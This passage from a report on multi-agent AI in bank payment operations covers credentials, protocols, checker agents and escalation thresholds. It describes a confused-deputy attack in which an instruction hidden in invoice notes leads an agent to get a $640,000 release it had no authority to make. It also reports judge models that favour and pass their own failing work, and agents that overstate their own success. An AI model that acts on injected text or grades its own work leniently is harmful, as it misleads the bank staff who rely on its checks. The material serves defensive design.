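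Ryt AI discards the messages, extracted fields and decisions when a session ends, which protects the customer's privacy. But the researchers also promise a full audit trail and cite production logs, and they don't explain which records survive. An investigator would need such records to tell whether a wrong amount came from the customer or from an agent.

### A payment in the HMASP prototype

The Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments (HMASP) leaves more of the routing to agents. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents it as a prototype from research led by Mastercard. The prototype has four levels of agents, and ordinary functions simulate the payment services, so no real money moves.

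A checkout request first goes to the conversational payment agent, which hands it to either a cards supervisor or a payments supervisor. The payments supervisor passes it to a routing agent, which starts the payment workflow. Ordinary program functions then carry out the payment, including a simulated card-industry identity check. A summary agent writes up the result, which goes back through the supervisor and the conversational agent to the user.

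If the workflow needs card details, it pauses and prompts the user for them. A program checks the card number's last digit, which is calculated from the others, to catch most typing errors. The system then stores the number and the functions fetch it from storage, so no agent has to copy it into a message. This guards against the number being lost or altered in handoffs, but a user can still enter a valid number for the wrong card.

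The team tested 11 language models on 1,000 short requests: 250 to register a card, 250 to retrieve a saved card, 250 to make a payment and 250 that had nothing to do with payments, such as a request for a joke. They measured how many tasks the system completed and how well the agents handed them over. Handoffs received an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of handoffs made that were correct) with recall (the share of expected handoffs that took place):

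F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the 250 payment requests, six of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Payments completed | Handoff score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 96.4% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 39.6% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.0% | 68.4% |
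| Magistral, 24 billion parameters | 3.2% | 63.7% |

Even the low F1 scores overstate how well the weakest models perform. Each payment should involve two handoffs, one to the supervisor and one to the workflow. Suppose every request reaches the right supervisor and then stops. Every handoff made is correct, so precision is 100%. Only half of the expected handoffs take place, so recall is 50%. The F1 score is 67%, even though the system has completed no payments. A bank should therefore count finished cases first and use handoff scores to find out where the others stopped.

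The handoff score can also be high when some tasks fail. The larger Qwen2.5 model scored 99.0% but failed to complete 11 of the 250 payments. Its successor, Qwen3, completed far fewer payments, although it registered 99.6% of new cards. A newer model can evidently make a network worse at some tasks, so a bank has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

GPT-4.1 failed only twice in the 750 requests that concerned cards or payments, but the sample is too small to show that the model is reliable enough for a bank. With no failures in 250 payments, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 120 failures a day on the invented desk.

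The requests were also easy, because the irrelevant ones were obviously irrelevant and all 250 payment requests required the same workflow. Chua and colleagues expect real payment services to affect the prototype's speed but not its basic behaviour. This seems optimistic, because a real card issuer can decline a payment or demand another check, and the agents would have to route those cases too.

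In HMASP, the user's role is to ask for the payment and supply the card details. The paper does not describe bank staff reviewing a payment or an agent's choice of route.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

A bank's systems can control what an agent does only if they can identify it, so each agent needs its own identity, such as a login or a cryptographic key that no other agent uses. If the desk's repair and submission agents shared one login, the payment system couldn't enforce the maker-checker rule between them. A BNY digital employee has a single login that identifies its whole bundle of agents, but separating duties within the bundle would require a further identity for each agent.

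An authorisation server checks who an agent is and what it may do, then issues it an access token, a digital pass that the agent attaches to its requests. (These are unrelated to the tokens of text that suppliers charge for.) Anyone who holds a copy of the usual kind of pass can use it, so a pass that expires after a few minutes is much less useful to a thief than a permanent password.

Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they recommend granting access only for the duration of the task and, in some cases, requiring a person to approve it first. If an agent begins to behave suspiciously, the system should revoke its permissions and any others derived from them.

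When an agent delegates part of its task, it should pass on only the permissions that the part requires. Any further delegate can receive the same permissions or fewer, never more. If P₁ is the first agent's set of permissions, P₂ the second's and P₃ the third's, then

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

where ⊆ means "is contained in". For a release limit, the lowest amount anywhere in the chain applies to everyone after it.

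The researchers suggest building such passes on Macaroons, a credential format from 2014. Whoever holds a Macaroon can add a restriction to it but cannot remove one. Each restriction enters a one-way calculation together with the previous signature:

new signature = HMAC(previous signature, new restriction)

HMAC is a standard function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. The delegate receives the new signature but not the previous one, so it can't reconstruct the more powerful pass. The payment system, which holds the original secret key, repeats the calculation and refuses the request if the signature doesn't match or the request breaks any restriction.

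### A $1 million release limit and one address field

Suppose the invented desk has an orchestrator that may edit addresses and release approved payments of up to $1 million each. A $640,000 payment it is handling lacks a country code. For the repair, the orchestrator creates a narrower pass, valid for five minutes and only for that field of that payment, with a release limit of $0.

| What the repair agent tries to do | Result |
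|---|---|
| Enter the country code in this payment | Accepted |
| Change the supplier's account number | Refused: wrong field |
| Enter a country code in another payment | Refused: wrong payment |
| Release $1 | Refused: the limit is $0 |
| Give another agent a pass to release $500 | Refused when used: the lower limit, $0, still applies |
| Correct the code again after ten minutes | Refused: the pass has expired |

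The payment system has to make these checks itself. If the restrictions appeared only in the repair agent's instructions, a confused or manipulated agent could still do everything in the table.

Even a single accepted action can be wrong, since the repair agent may enter the code for Australia instead of the United Kingdom. The orchestrator can narrow the pass further to allow only the value that the lookup agent found and the screening agent checked, which leaves the repair agent with no decision to make.

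The example also exposes a conflict with the maker-checker rule. If permissions can only narrow, the orchestrator must hold the right to edit addresses before it can pass that right on. It can then both edit and release a payment. The bank can avoid this by having the authorisation server give the edit permission directly to the repair agent, or by letting the orchestrator grant the permission without being able to use it, which Tomašev and colleagues call a meta-permission. In both cases, approval has to come from someone who didn't order the correction.

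Issuing each of the five agents a separate pass for every payment would take 50,000 passes a day for 10,000 daily payments, or fewer than one a second on average. Software can easily handle that, but people couldn't approve each pass.

### When one agent borrows another's powers

Even with a release limit of $0, the repair agent can request that the orchestrator release the money. It might report that the address is correct, the customer has confirmed everything and the payment is urgent. If the orchestrator relies on this report and uses its own permission to release the $640,000, the repair agent has caused a payment it had no authority to release.

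Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. An outsider or a weaker program gets a more powerful program to misuse its legitimate authority. Ordinary text can be enough to do this to a language model. An attacker could hide an instruction in the notes on an invoice. The repair agent could then copy it into its report without any intention to deceive, and every pass in the chain would still be valid.

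A message from a less powerful agent should therefore count only as information, not as permission. The payment system should release the money only if its own records contain a separate approval from a person or system entitled to give it. That approval should apply only to the exact contents of the payment. If an agent later edits the account number, the approval lapses and someone has to approve the new version.

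Another defence is for the orchestrator to use the requesting agent's permissions, instead of its own, when it acts on that agent's suggestion. This works well for reading data, because an agent that isn't allowed to see a customer's balance can't then get it by asking one that is. It works less well for payments, because nearly every release follows a report from an agent that isn't allowed to release anything, so the separate approval is necessary there.

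### What MCP and A2A carry

A bank that buys agents from several suppliers needs common formats for their messages. Anthropic introduced MCP (Model Context Protocol) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google introduced A2A (Agent2Agent) in 2025 to connect agents to other agents. Both protocols carry parts of a delegation, but neither can determine how much authority an agent should have.

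| Part of the delegation | What the protocols carry | What the bank must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and inputs | A2A: a task and messages with text, files or data. MCP: a request to a tool | What the agent needs to know |
| Limits and authority | MCP: an access token with named permissions. A2A: credentials with each request | Which agent may do what, up to which amount and for how long |
| Proof of completion | A2A: the task's status and its product. MCP: the tool's result | Whether the result is correct |
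| Route back | A2A: a status that pauses the task until someone authorises it | Who answers, and by what deadline |

The current rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) date from 28 July 2026. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a tool can comply with MCP without checking permissions. Where a tool does use the standard web method, each token is valid for only one server, and that server may not accept or pass on tokens meant for others. This blocks one simple way of borrowing authority. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes the tokens as short-lived. A change announced with the new version also limits login credentials to the authorisation server that issued them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

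The July version of MCP includes named permissions, such as one to read files and another to write them. An earlier criticism by Tomašev and colleagues, in February 2026, that MCP gives an agent either full use of a tool or none ("binary access"), is therefore too strong for this version. But the protocol doesn't define a permission to edit one address field or to release up to $1 million. The bank has to create such permissions and program its payment system to enforce them.

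MCP also lets an agent's permissions grow. If the agent lacks a permission, the server can name the one it needs, and the agent can then request a new token that combines its old permissions with the new one. This is convenient when a task turns out to need more access, but it conflicts with a delegation chain in which permissions can only narrow. For the repair agent, the bank's authorisation server would have to refuse every request for permissions beyond the original delegation.

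The design of that server is outside MCP's scope. Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes mainly clarify how established login and permission methods apply to agents, and that firms should extend their existing access controls instead of building new ones. That is reassuring for a bank whose controls are already in order, but it doesn't help much with payment limits for individual agents if those controls so far cover only people and whole applications.

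The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, describes four basic objects in A2A. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task records the work and its current state, a message carries information between agents, and an artifact is the product of the work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* doesn't require agents to reveal their plans, internal reasoning or tools to one another. This protects suppliers' secrets, but the receiving agent sees only the result unless the bank requires evidence with it.

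An agent card does not grant permission either. The supplier can sign it, which helps establish its origin, but Lin (2026) stresses in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that the bank must still check credentials and decide which agents may connect. Agents obtain those credentials outside A2A. An earlier version of A2A Protocol's specification requires the receiving agent to check them with every request.

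A2A lets an agent pause a task and report that it needs further authorisation. The agent that delegated the task can then pause its own task and pass the request on, and so on up the chain until it reaches a person. According to the current draft, quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the pause itself authorises nothing, and the protocol doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The bank's own software therefore has to ensure that a manager's approval of one address correction doesn't also cover the next payment.

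## Having agents check one another's work

An agent with narrow permissions can still make a mistake within them, such as entering the code for the wrong place called York. Banks guard against such mistakes with the maker-checker rule, under which one person prepares an entry and another approves it. This works among people because the approver reads the documents independently and may notice what the preparer missed. Two agents with separate logins can comply with the rule even if they are copies of the same language model working from the same summary. The checker may then misread an address in the same way the maker did.

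A bank can make a check more independent in four ways. On the invented payment-repair desk, they could look like this:

- Another model: the checker runs on a language model from a different supplier.
- Other evidence: the checker reads the invoice and past payments to the supplier, not the lookup agent's summary.
- Other instructions: the checker looks for reasons why the address might be in a different country.
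- Ordinary code: a program compares the account number in the repaired payment with the one in the customer's order.

Code is the most independent of these because it doesn't interpret anything, but it can test only what someone can write down as a rule. For everything else, the value of a check depends on how often the checker and the maker are wrong on the same cases.

### How often models make the same mistake

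Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. A bank that pays for two of the best models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

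Models agreed more closely in a newer test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A few questions were unfair, for instance because they concerned a document the models didn't have, but most errors came on questions that other models answered correctly.

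Both percentages describe cases in which the models had already failed. A bank also needs to know how much more likely the checker is to fail when the maker does. Some researchers measure this for panels of judges, which are models that grade other models' output. They express the result as a number of effective votes, meaning how many fully independent judges would provide the same amount of evidence:

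effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, so together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.36, or about 2.8, independent judges.

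The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

Using a checker from another model family (a supplier's line of related models) reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Changing the prompt helped less than changing the family, so new instructions for the same model look like a poor substitute for a different model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds, and that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. None of these tests involved payments, so a bank has to measure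 how often its models make the same errors on its own cases.

### Judges that favour their own model

A checker that runs on the same model as the maker may also be too lenient. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

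Every judge placed its own answer higher, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. It appeared even when the makers' names were hidden, and revealing them reduced it by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names offers little protection. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study cannot show whose rankings were more accurate.

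Exact criteria don't remove self-preference bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether pieces of code passed particular tests, which a program could verify. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. The cause may be repeated misunderstanding more than favouritism, because a model that misread the task when writing the code may misread it again when grading. On another set of tasks, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

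Some tests have found no such bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), two models marked answers against a fixed rubric, and each gave its own answers and the other's nearly the same score, but two models are too few to generalize from. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list, so the selections had no writing style. The models' preference for their own work disappeared when they judged blind, but labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whichever model had made it.

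Favouritism probably matters less for payment fields than for written reports, because a country code has no writing style for the checker to recognise. The bank should still leave out any label that identifies whose work it is. On the desk, there is a bigger risk than favouritism that the checker will misread a payment in the same way as the agent it is checking.

### What a second agent should see first

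In the simplest review, a second agent receives the maker's result and explanation and judges whether they are right. This takes little work, but the explanation can sway the checker before it examines the case.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with three small open models. Copies of a model answered a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answered again. The researchers made some agents answer as soon as they had read the messages. Of the Qwen3.5-9B agents that eventually changed their answer, 65.4% had already switched to the new one before writing any reasoning of their own, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. For the same model, the other agents' reasoning accounted for 69% of their influence, and their answers alone accounted for the rest.

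This complicates the earlier advice to pass on the reason for a choice at each handoff. A person or agent investigating a disputed payment needs that reason, but a checker should first get the invoice and the address without it. Once the checker has worked out the country for itself, a program can compare the two answers, and the reasons become useful only if the answers differ.

A blind check takes about as much work as doing the task again. That is practical for a country lookup. For a long report, the bank can instead have the checker compare each statement with the underlying records, which is usually easier than writing the report.

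### When voting helps

In a vote, several agents answer separately and the most common answer wins. Suppose three lookup agents are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority can be wrong only if at least two agents fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

A vote among the three agents reduces the number of wrong countries from 100 to about three in 10,000 payments if the agents' errors are independent. If the agents always fail on the same addresses, the vote corrects none of the 100 errors.

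Real panels fall between these extremes. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote can't identify which. Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors. The weaker models probably contributed too, since their votes counted as much as the best model's. The panel in *SynthAVE*, by contrast, did better than all of its judges.

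Voting is therefore most promising when the agents are about equally good and fail on different cases. A bank with one clearly better model should test whether voting outperforms that model alone before paying for the others.

### Debate and the shared wrong answer

In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and arguments and then revise their own. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theories of what this achieves. Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, debate can outperform a majority vote on the agents' initial answers. Choi and colleagues show that if the agents are alike, debate does not change the expected share of correct answers, although it can make the agents' errors more similar.

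The experiments are closer to Choi's result. Batra and colleagues found that debate improved on a simple vote by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. All three debaters agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than agents that reconsidered alone. On questions where they initially disagreed, three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that never saw one another's answers.

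These were copies of small models, but a panel of different models behaved similarly. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven judges from seven providers decided whether pieces of code were correct. After one round of debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Before the debate, at least one judge dissented on about two-thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. The comparison covers only the 291 of 600 cases in which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and these were easier than average.

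The two studies differ on why agents agree more after a debate. Most of the rise in agreement among Shu's judges also appeared when they reconsidered without seeing other verdicts. Batra's agents stayed divided much more often when they reconsidered alone than when they debated. In both cases, agreement after a debate is weak evidence that a payment is right.

Debate works better when most agents start with the right answer. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority reached the right answer more than 97% of the time, but weaker models tended to defer to a wrong majority. Debate may also help when agents hold different documents, because one agent's message can then contain a fact the others lack.

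Discussion between agents also delays a trading desk. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, put the delay at one to three seconds per round of discussion, and prefer systems that verify an output before acting on it. A few seconds hardly matter in payment repair, where the bigger problem is that discussion can hide a disagreement between agents. The bank should collect and store each agent's separate answer before any discussion, and stop the payment if the answers differ.

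### Co-Investigator AI's judging agent

Financial firms in the United States must report suspected money laundering to the authorities, normally within 30 days of detecting it. The final stages of preparing a report take 25 to 315 minutes, according to an official estimate. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a network that drafts the written account of what happened:

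1. Software organises the transactions and customer data, and a privacy layer masks sensitive details before they reach outside language models.
2. A crime-type agent looks for warning signs and ranks the likely offences, such as identity theft or the exploitation of an elderly customer.
3. A planning agent, which is the orchestrator, starts the specialist agents the case needs. Seven specialists cover areas such as transaction patterns, country risk, unusual locations and disputed payments. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists.
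4. A writing agent combines the findings into a draft.
5. A judging agent checks the draft and sends any problems to a feedback agent, which prompts a review by the investigator.
6. A human investigator corrects and validates the report.

The judging agent compares amounts, dates, places and identities with the original data, so it could catch a transaction that the writing agent invented. It also compares the draft with the specialists' findings, which can show that the draft misstates a finding, but not that the specialist was wrong. The paper doesn't say whether the judging and writing agents use different models, or how many errors the judging agent caught or missed.

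Six investigators from an unnamed global financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.52 and efficiency 3.06. Naik and colleagues divide these scores by five and present the results as drafts that are 70% complete and a time saving of about 61%. But they report no measured times, and 3.06 is just above the midpoint of the scale. The 100% for detecting unusual locations also reflects full marks from the raters, so it doesn't show that the system found every case.

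The paper doesn't give the number of drafts or a comparison with investigators who worked without the system. The ratings suggest that experienced staff found the drafts moderately useful, but they can't show whether the judging agent made the reports more accurate.

### What a checker does for the desk

On the invented desk, 490 of the 10,000 daily payments are wrong. Suppose a checking agent reviews every payment before approval and wrongly stops 2% of the correct ones. The result depends on whether it shares the maker's mistakes:

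| Invented figures per day | Independent checker | Checker that shares 60% of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments before the check | 490 | 490 |
| Missed because the checker makes the same mistake | 0 | 294 |
| Caught (90% of the rest) | 441 | 176 |
| Still wrong after the check | 49 | 314 |
| Correct payments stopped | 190 | 190 |

If s is the share of mistakes in common and c is the share of the others that the checker catches, the number still wrong is

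490 × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)]

With s = 0.6 and c = 0.9, this gives 490 × 0.64, or about 314. The checker looks 90% effective if the bank tests it on errors unlike the maker's, but it catches only 36% of the desk's actual errors. The 0.6 for s is an assumption for this example, not the 60% from the multiple-choice tests, which counted only questions that both models got wrong.

A more careful checker of the same kind would hardly help. Even if it caught every mistake it didn't share with the first agent, 294 wrong payments would remain, only 20 fewer. Halving the overlap to 30% would leave about 181, or 133 fewer, even if the checker still caught the same proportion of the unshared mistakes. The bank gains much more from giving the checker different evidence or using a different model than from telling the same model to check harder.

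False alarms also make up a larger share of stopped payments when the checker shares the mistakes of the agent it checks. Of the 366 payments this checker stops each day, 190 (52%) are correct, whereas the share would be 30% with an independent checker. If clearing each of the 190 took the five or six minutes BNY reported for its old validations, clerks would spend 16 to 19 hours a day on them.

### Which fields to check with code

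Code should check every field for which the bank has an exact value or rule to compare against. An agent or a person should check what a field means:

| Payment field | Check with code | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | Both match the customer's order | What the customer meant, if the order contradicts the invoice |
| Account number | The check digits are valid and the number matches the order | Whether a request to change the account is genuine |
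| Country code | The code exists and is the one the screening agent checked | Which country an ambiguous address belongs to |
| Supplier's name | The name is not identical to one on a sanctions list | Whether a similar name belongs to the same company or person |
| Payment reference | The length and characters are allowed | What an unclear description refers to |

The code checks can run on every payment at almost no cost, and they leave the checking agent with fewer questions to answer.

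If error-free software writes the record and gathers the results, as in the earlier calculation, about 297 wrong payments reach the checker instead of 490. A checker that shares 60% of the remaining mistakes then leaves about 190 wrong payments, compared with 314. Most of these come from misread faults, ambiguous addresses and doubtful name matches, so the bank should spend its money for a second model and more evidence on those cases.

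## Deciding when an agent should escalate to a human

Even with a good checking agent, some payments must go to a person, either because the bank has reserved the decision for its staff or because the agents are too uncertain to decide.

These two situations call for different rules. For mandatory escalation, the bank lists in advance the cases that an agent must hand to a human, however confident the agent is. For cases in which the agent is unsure, the bank sets an escalation threshold, and the agent hands a case to a human when its estimated probability of being right is below that threshold.

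### Cases that always go to a person

For the invented payment-repair desk, the mandatory rules could look like this:

| Trigger | Invented rule | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Any payment above $1 million | The payment system compares two numbers |
| Sanctions match | Any name that resembles one on a sanctions list | Screening software reports near matches |
| Vulnerable customer | Signs of illness, bereavement or pressure from another person | An agent reads the customer's messages |
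| Irreversible act | The release of money to an account the bank has never paid before | The payment system looks up past payments |

Ordinary software can enforce three of these rules. The rule on vulnerable customers depends on an agent noticing signs of vulnerability in a message, and the bank should accept many false alarms under that rule.

Singapore's media and communications authority, IMDA, has published guidance on such rules in its framework for AI agents, which a minister announced on 22 January 2026, as Computer Weekly reported. IMDA recommends checkpoints that require human approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Fintech News Singapore gives making payments as an example of an irreversible action. On a strict reading, a person would then have to approve all 10,000 of the desk's daily payments, and an escalation threshold would serve no purpose.

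A white paper from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, seems more permissive. Its framework, SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), covers how firms authorise an agent's actions, when human oversight starts and what firms record. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, firms have applied it to agents that carry out routine transactions within predefined mandates. Under such a mandate, people approve a class of payments in advance instead of approving each payment. The desk's calculations below assume such a mandate.

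Agents that talk to customers also need a rule for people who ask for a human. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, includes a written policy for a fictional bank. Under this policy, the agent should transfer a customer only if it has no other option, and should ask the customer first. If the agent can solve the problem but the customer still wants a person, it may transfer them after the fourth request.

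The fictional bank's policy guards against needless escalation. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), an airline's agent had determined that the rules forbade a refund for a completed flight, but it transferred the customer as soon as he demanded a supervisor. However, a vulnerable customer should not have to ask four times. The policy allows specific rules to override the general one, and a real bank would need such an exception for vulnerable customers.

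Waiting too long can also make the human less useful. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba. Staff who stepped in early on their own initiative could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. Staff who took over after an algorithm had detected frustration were much less effective at restoring the quality of service, though frustrated customers may have had harder problems from the start. Even so, a bank shouldn't use visible frustration as its only trigger for escalation.

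### The escalation threshold

Where no mandatory rule applies, the bank can calculate the threshold from two costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, call the cost of a human review c_l and the cost of a wrong action c_w. If p is the probability that the agent is right, its two options cost the following:

- Escalating costs c_l, whether the agent was right or wrong.
- Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, which makes (1 − p) × c_w on average.

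Escalation is therefore cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives the rule for escalation:

p < 1 − c_l / c_w

On the invented desk, a review costs $5 and an error costs $250, so an agent should escalate when it is less than 98% likely to be right (1 − 5/250). At 97%, acting would cost an average of $7.50, which is more than the review. At 99%, acting would cost an average of $2.50, so the agent should act.

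The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 75% if an error costs four times as much as a review, and 98% if an error costs 50 times as much.

The formula also helps explain why banks need mandatory limits. If a wrong payment could lose the bank $1 million, the threshold would be 99.9995%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is that reliable, the bank would need to see it make about 600,000 such payments in a row without an error. With a fixed limit on the amount, the bank doesn't have to rely on an estimate that it couldn't verify.

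The rule assumes that the costs are known, the reviewer is always right and p is accurate. If an agent overestimates p by μ, it behaves as if the threshold were lower by μ. For example, if it overestimates p by nine points, the desk's 98% threshold becomes 89% in practice.

### How cautious eight models were

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when language models escalate without being given a threshold. The models had to predict recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and films, with a fifth set on moral dilemmas as a side check.

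The researchers drew 10,000 accepted and 10,000 rejected loan applications from the records of the lender LendingClub. The model read details such as the loan amount and the applicant's credit score and debt-to-income ratio, then predicted whether the lender had approved the loan. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the lender's decision, whether or not the borrower repaid.

Each case came with an accuracy signal, a sentence on how well a simple statistical rule predicts such cases. One signal was that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then had to either act on it or escalate. In the basic version of the test, nobody told it what a review or an error would cost.

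The researchers then fitted a line to each model's escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. They defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
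| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means the line never fell to 50%, so the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. The thresholds are rough summaries, because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased.

The right threshold depends on costs the models weren't given, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. On the invented desk, GPT-5-mini would act on payments with only slightly better than even odds of being right, while Mixtral 8x7B would send most payments to staff. A model's size doesn't predict its threshold. The larger of the two Qwen models had the higher threshold, but GPT-5-mini's was much lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano.

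The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without the signal. They took the estimate to be the accuracy at which the model had escalated equally often with the signal. It was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is indirect, because a model may also escalate more or less for other reasons when information is missing.

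These errors can cancel out in an average. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% overall, close to its actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments. A bank that checked only the average would miss both the needless escalations and the unreported errors.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The researchers next tried to bring two models closer to the right threshold. They told them that an error is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes the threshold 75%, and also gave them more room to reason. The table shows how often each model made the better choice between acting and escalating.

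| Help given | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Combining both kinds of help worked best, but GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice in about one case in eight. The tests with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, while the others used 250.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that take the accuracy from the signal, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With 97% accuracy and a cost ratio of 50, the result is 3% × 50 = 1.5, which is above 1, so the model should escalate. After training, the model made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of cases, even on the film data, which it had not been trained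 on.

Without the signal, the share of right choices fell to 84.7% for hotel bookings and 84.0% for loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, which was usually between 75% and 85% and tended to be too high. When an error cost four times as much as a review, the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

So the training taught the model to apply the rule, but not to recognise its own mistakes. On a payment desk, nobody knows in advance how likely an agent is to be right about a particular address. The bank would have to estimate this from past results, such as how often the lookup agent was right about addresses with a postcode and how often it was right about those without one.

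### Calibration and telling cases apart

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. If an agent is well calibrated, about 90 in 100 of the payments it rates as 90% likely to be correct turn out to be correct.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared three advanced models' estimates of success with their actual success rates on 100 difficult software repairs. After seeing the finished repairs, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average success probability of 73%, but only 35% worked. The estimated and actual rates were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These repairs are much harder than finding a country, so the gaps on a payment desk may be smaller.

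Asking the model to look for faults before giving its estimate reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also cost more than twice as much. Statistically correcting GPT-5.2-Codex's original estimates reduced its error to 0.01.

A correction like this changes the level of confidence but can't separate good work from bad. Researchers measure that ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the ordinary review after the repair, the three models scored only 0.51 to 0.58.

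At the invented desk, 95.1% of payments are right overall. An agent that gave every payment a confidence of 95.1% would be perfectly calibrated, but every payment would fall below the 98% threshold and go to a person. The threshold saves money only if the agent's confidence is higher for the payments it gets right than for those it gets wrong.

A bank that can't put a price on an error can instead choose escalation thresholds that keep errors to a target rate. *LoMASA* (2026), a system that helps sales staff prepare quotes, does this after correcting the model's confidence. It takes that confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, not from a number the model writes down. This method suits a bank with a fixed tolerance for errors, but it can't show whether the last few reviews needed to meet the target are worth their cost.

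### Escalating during a task

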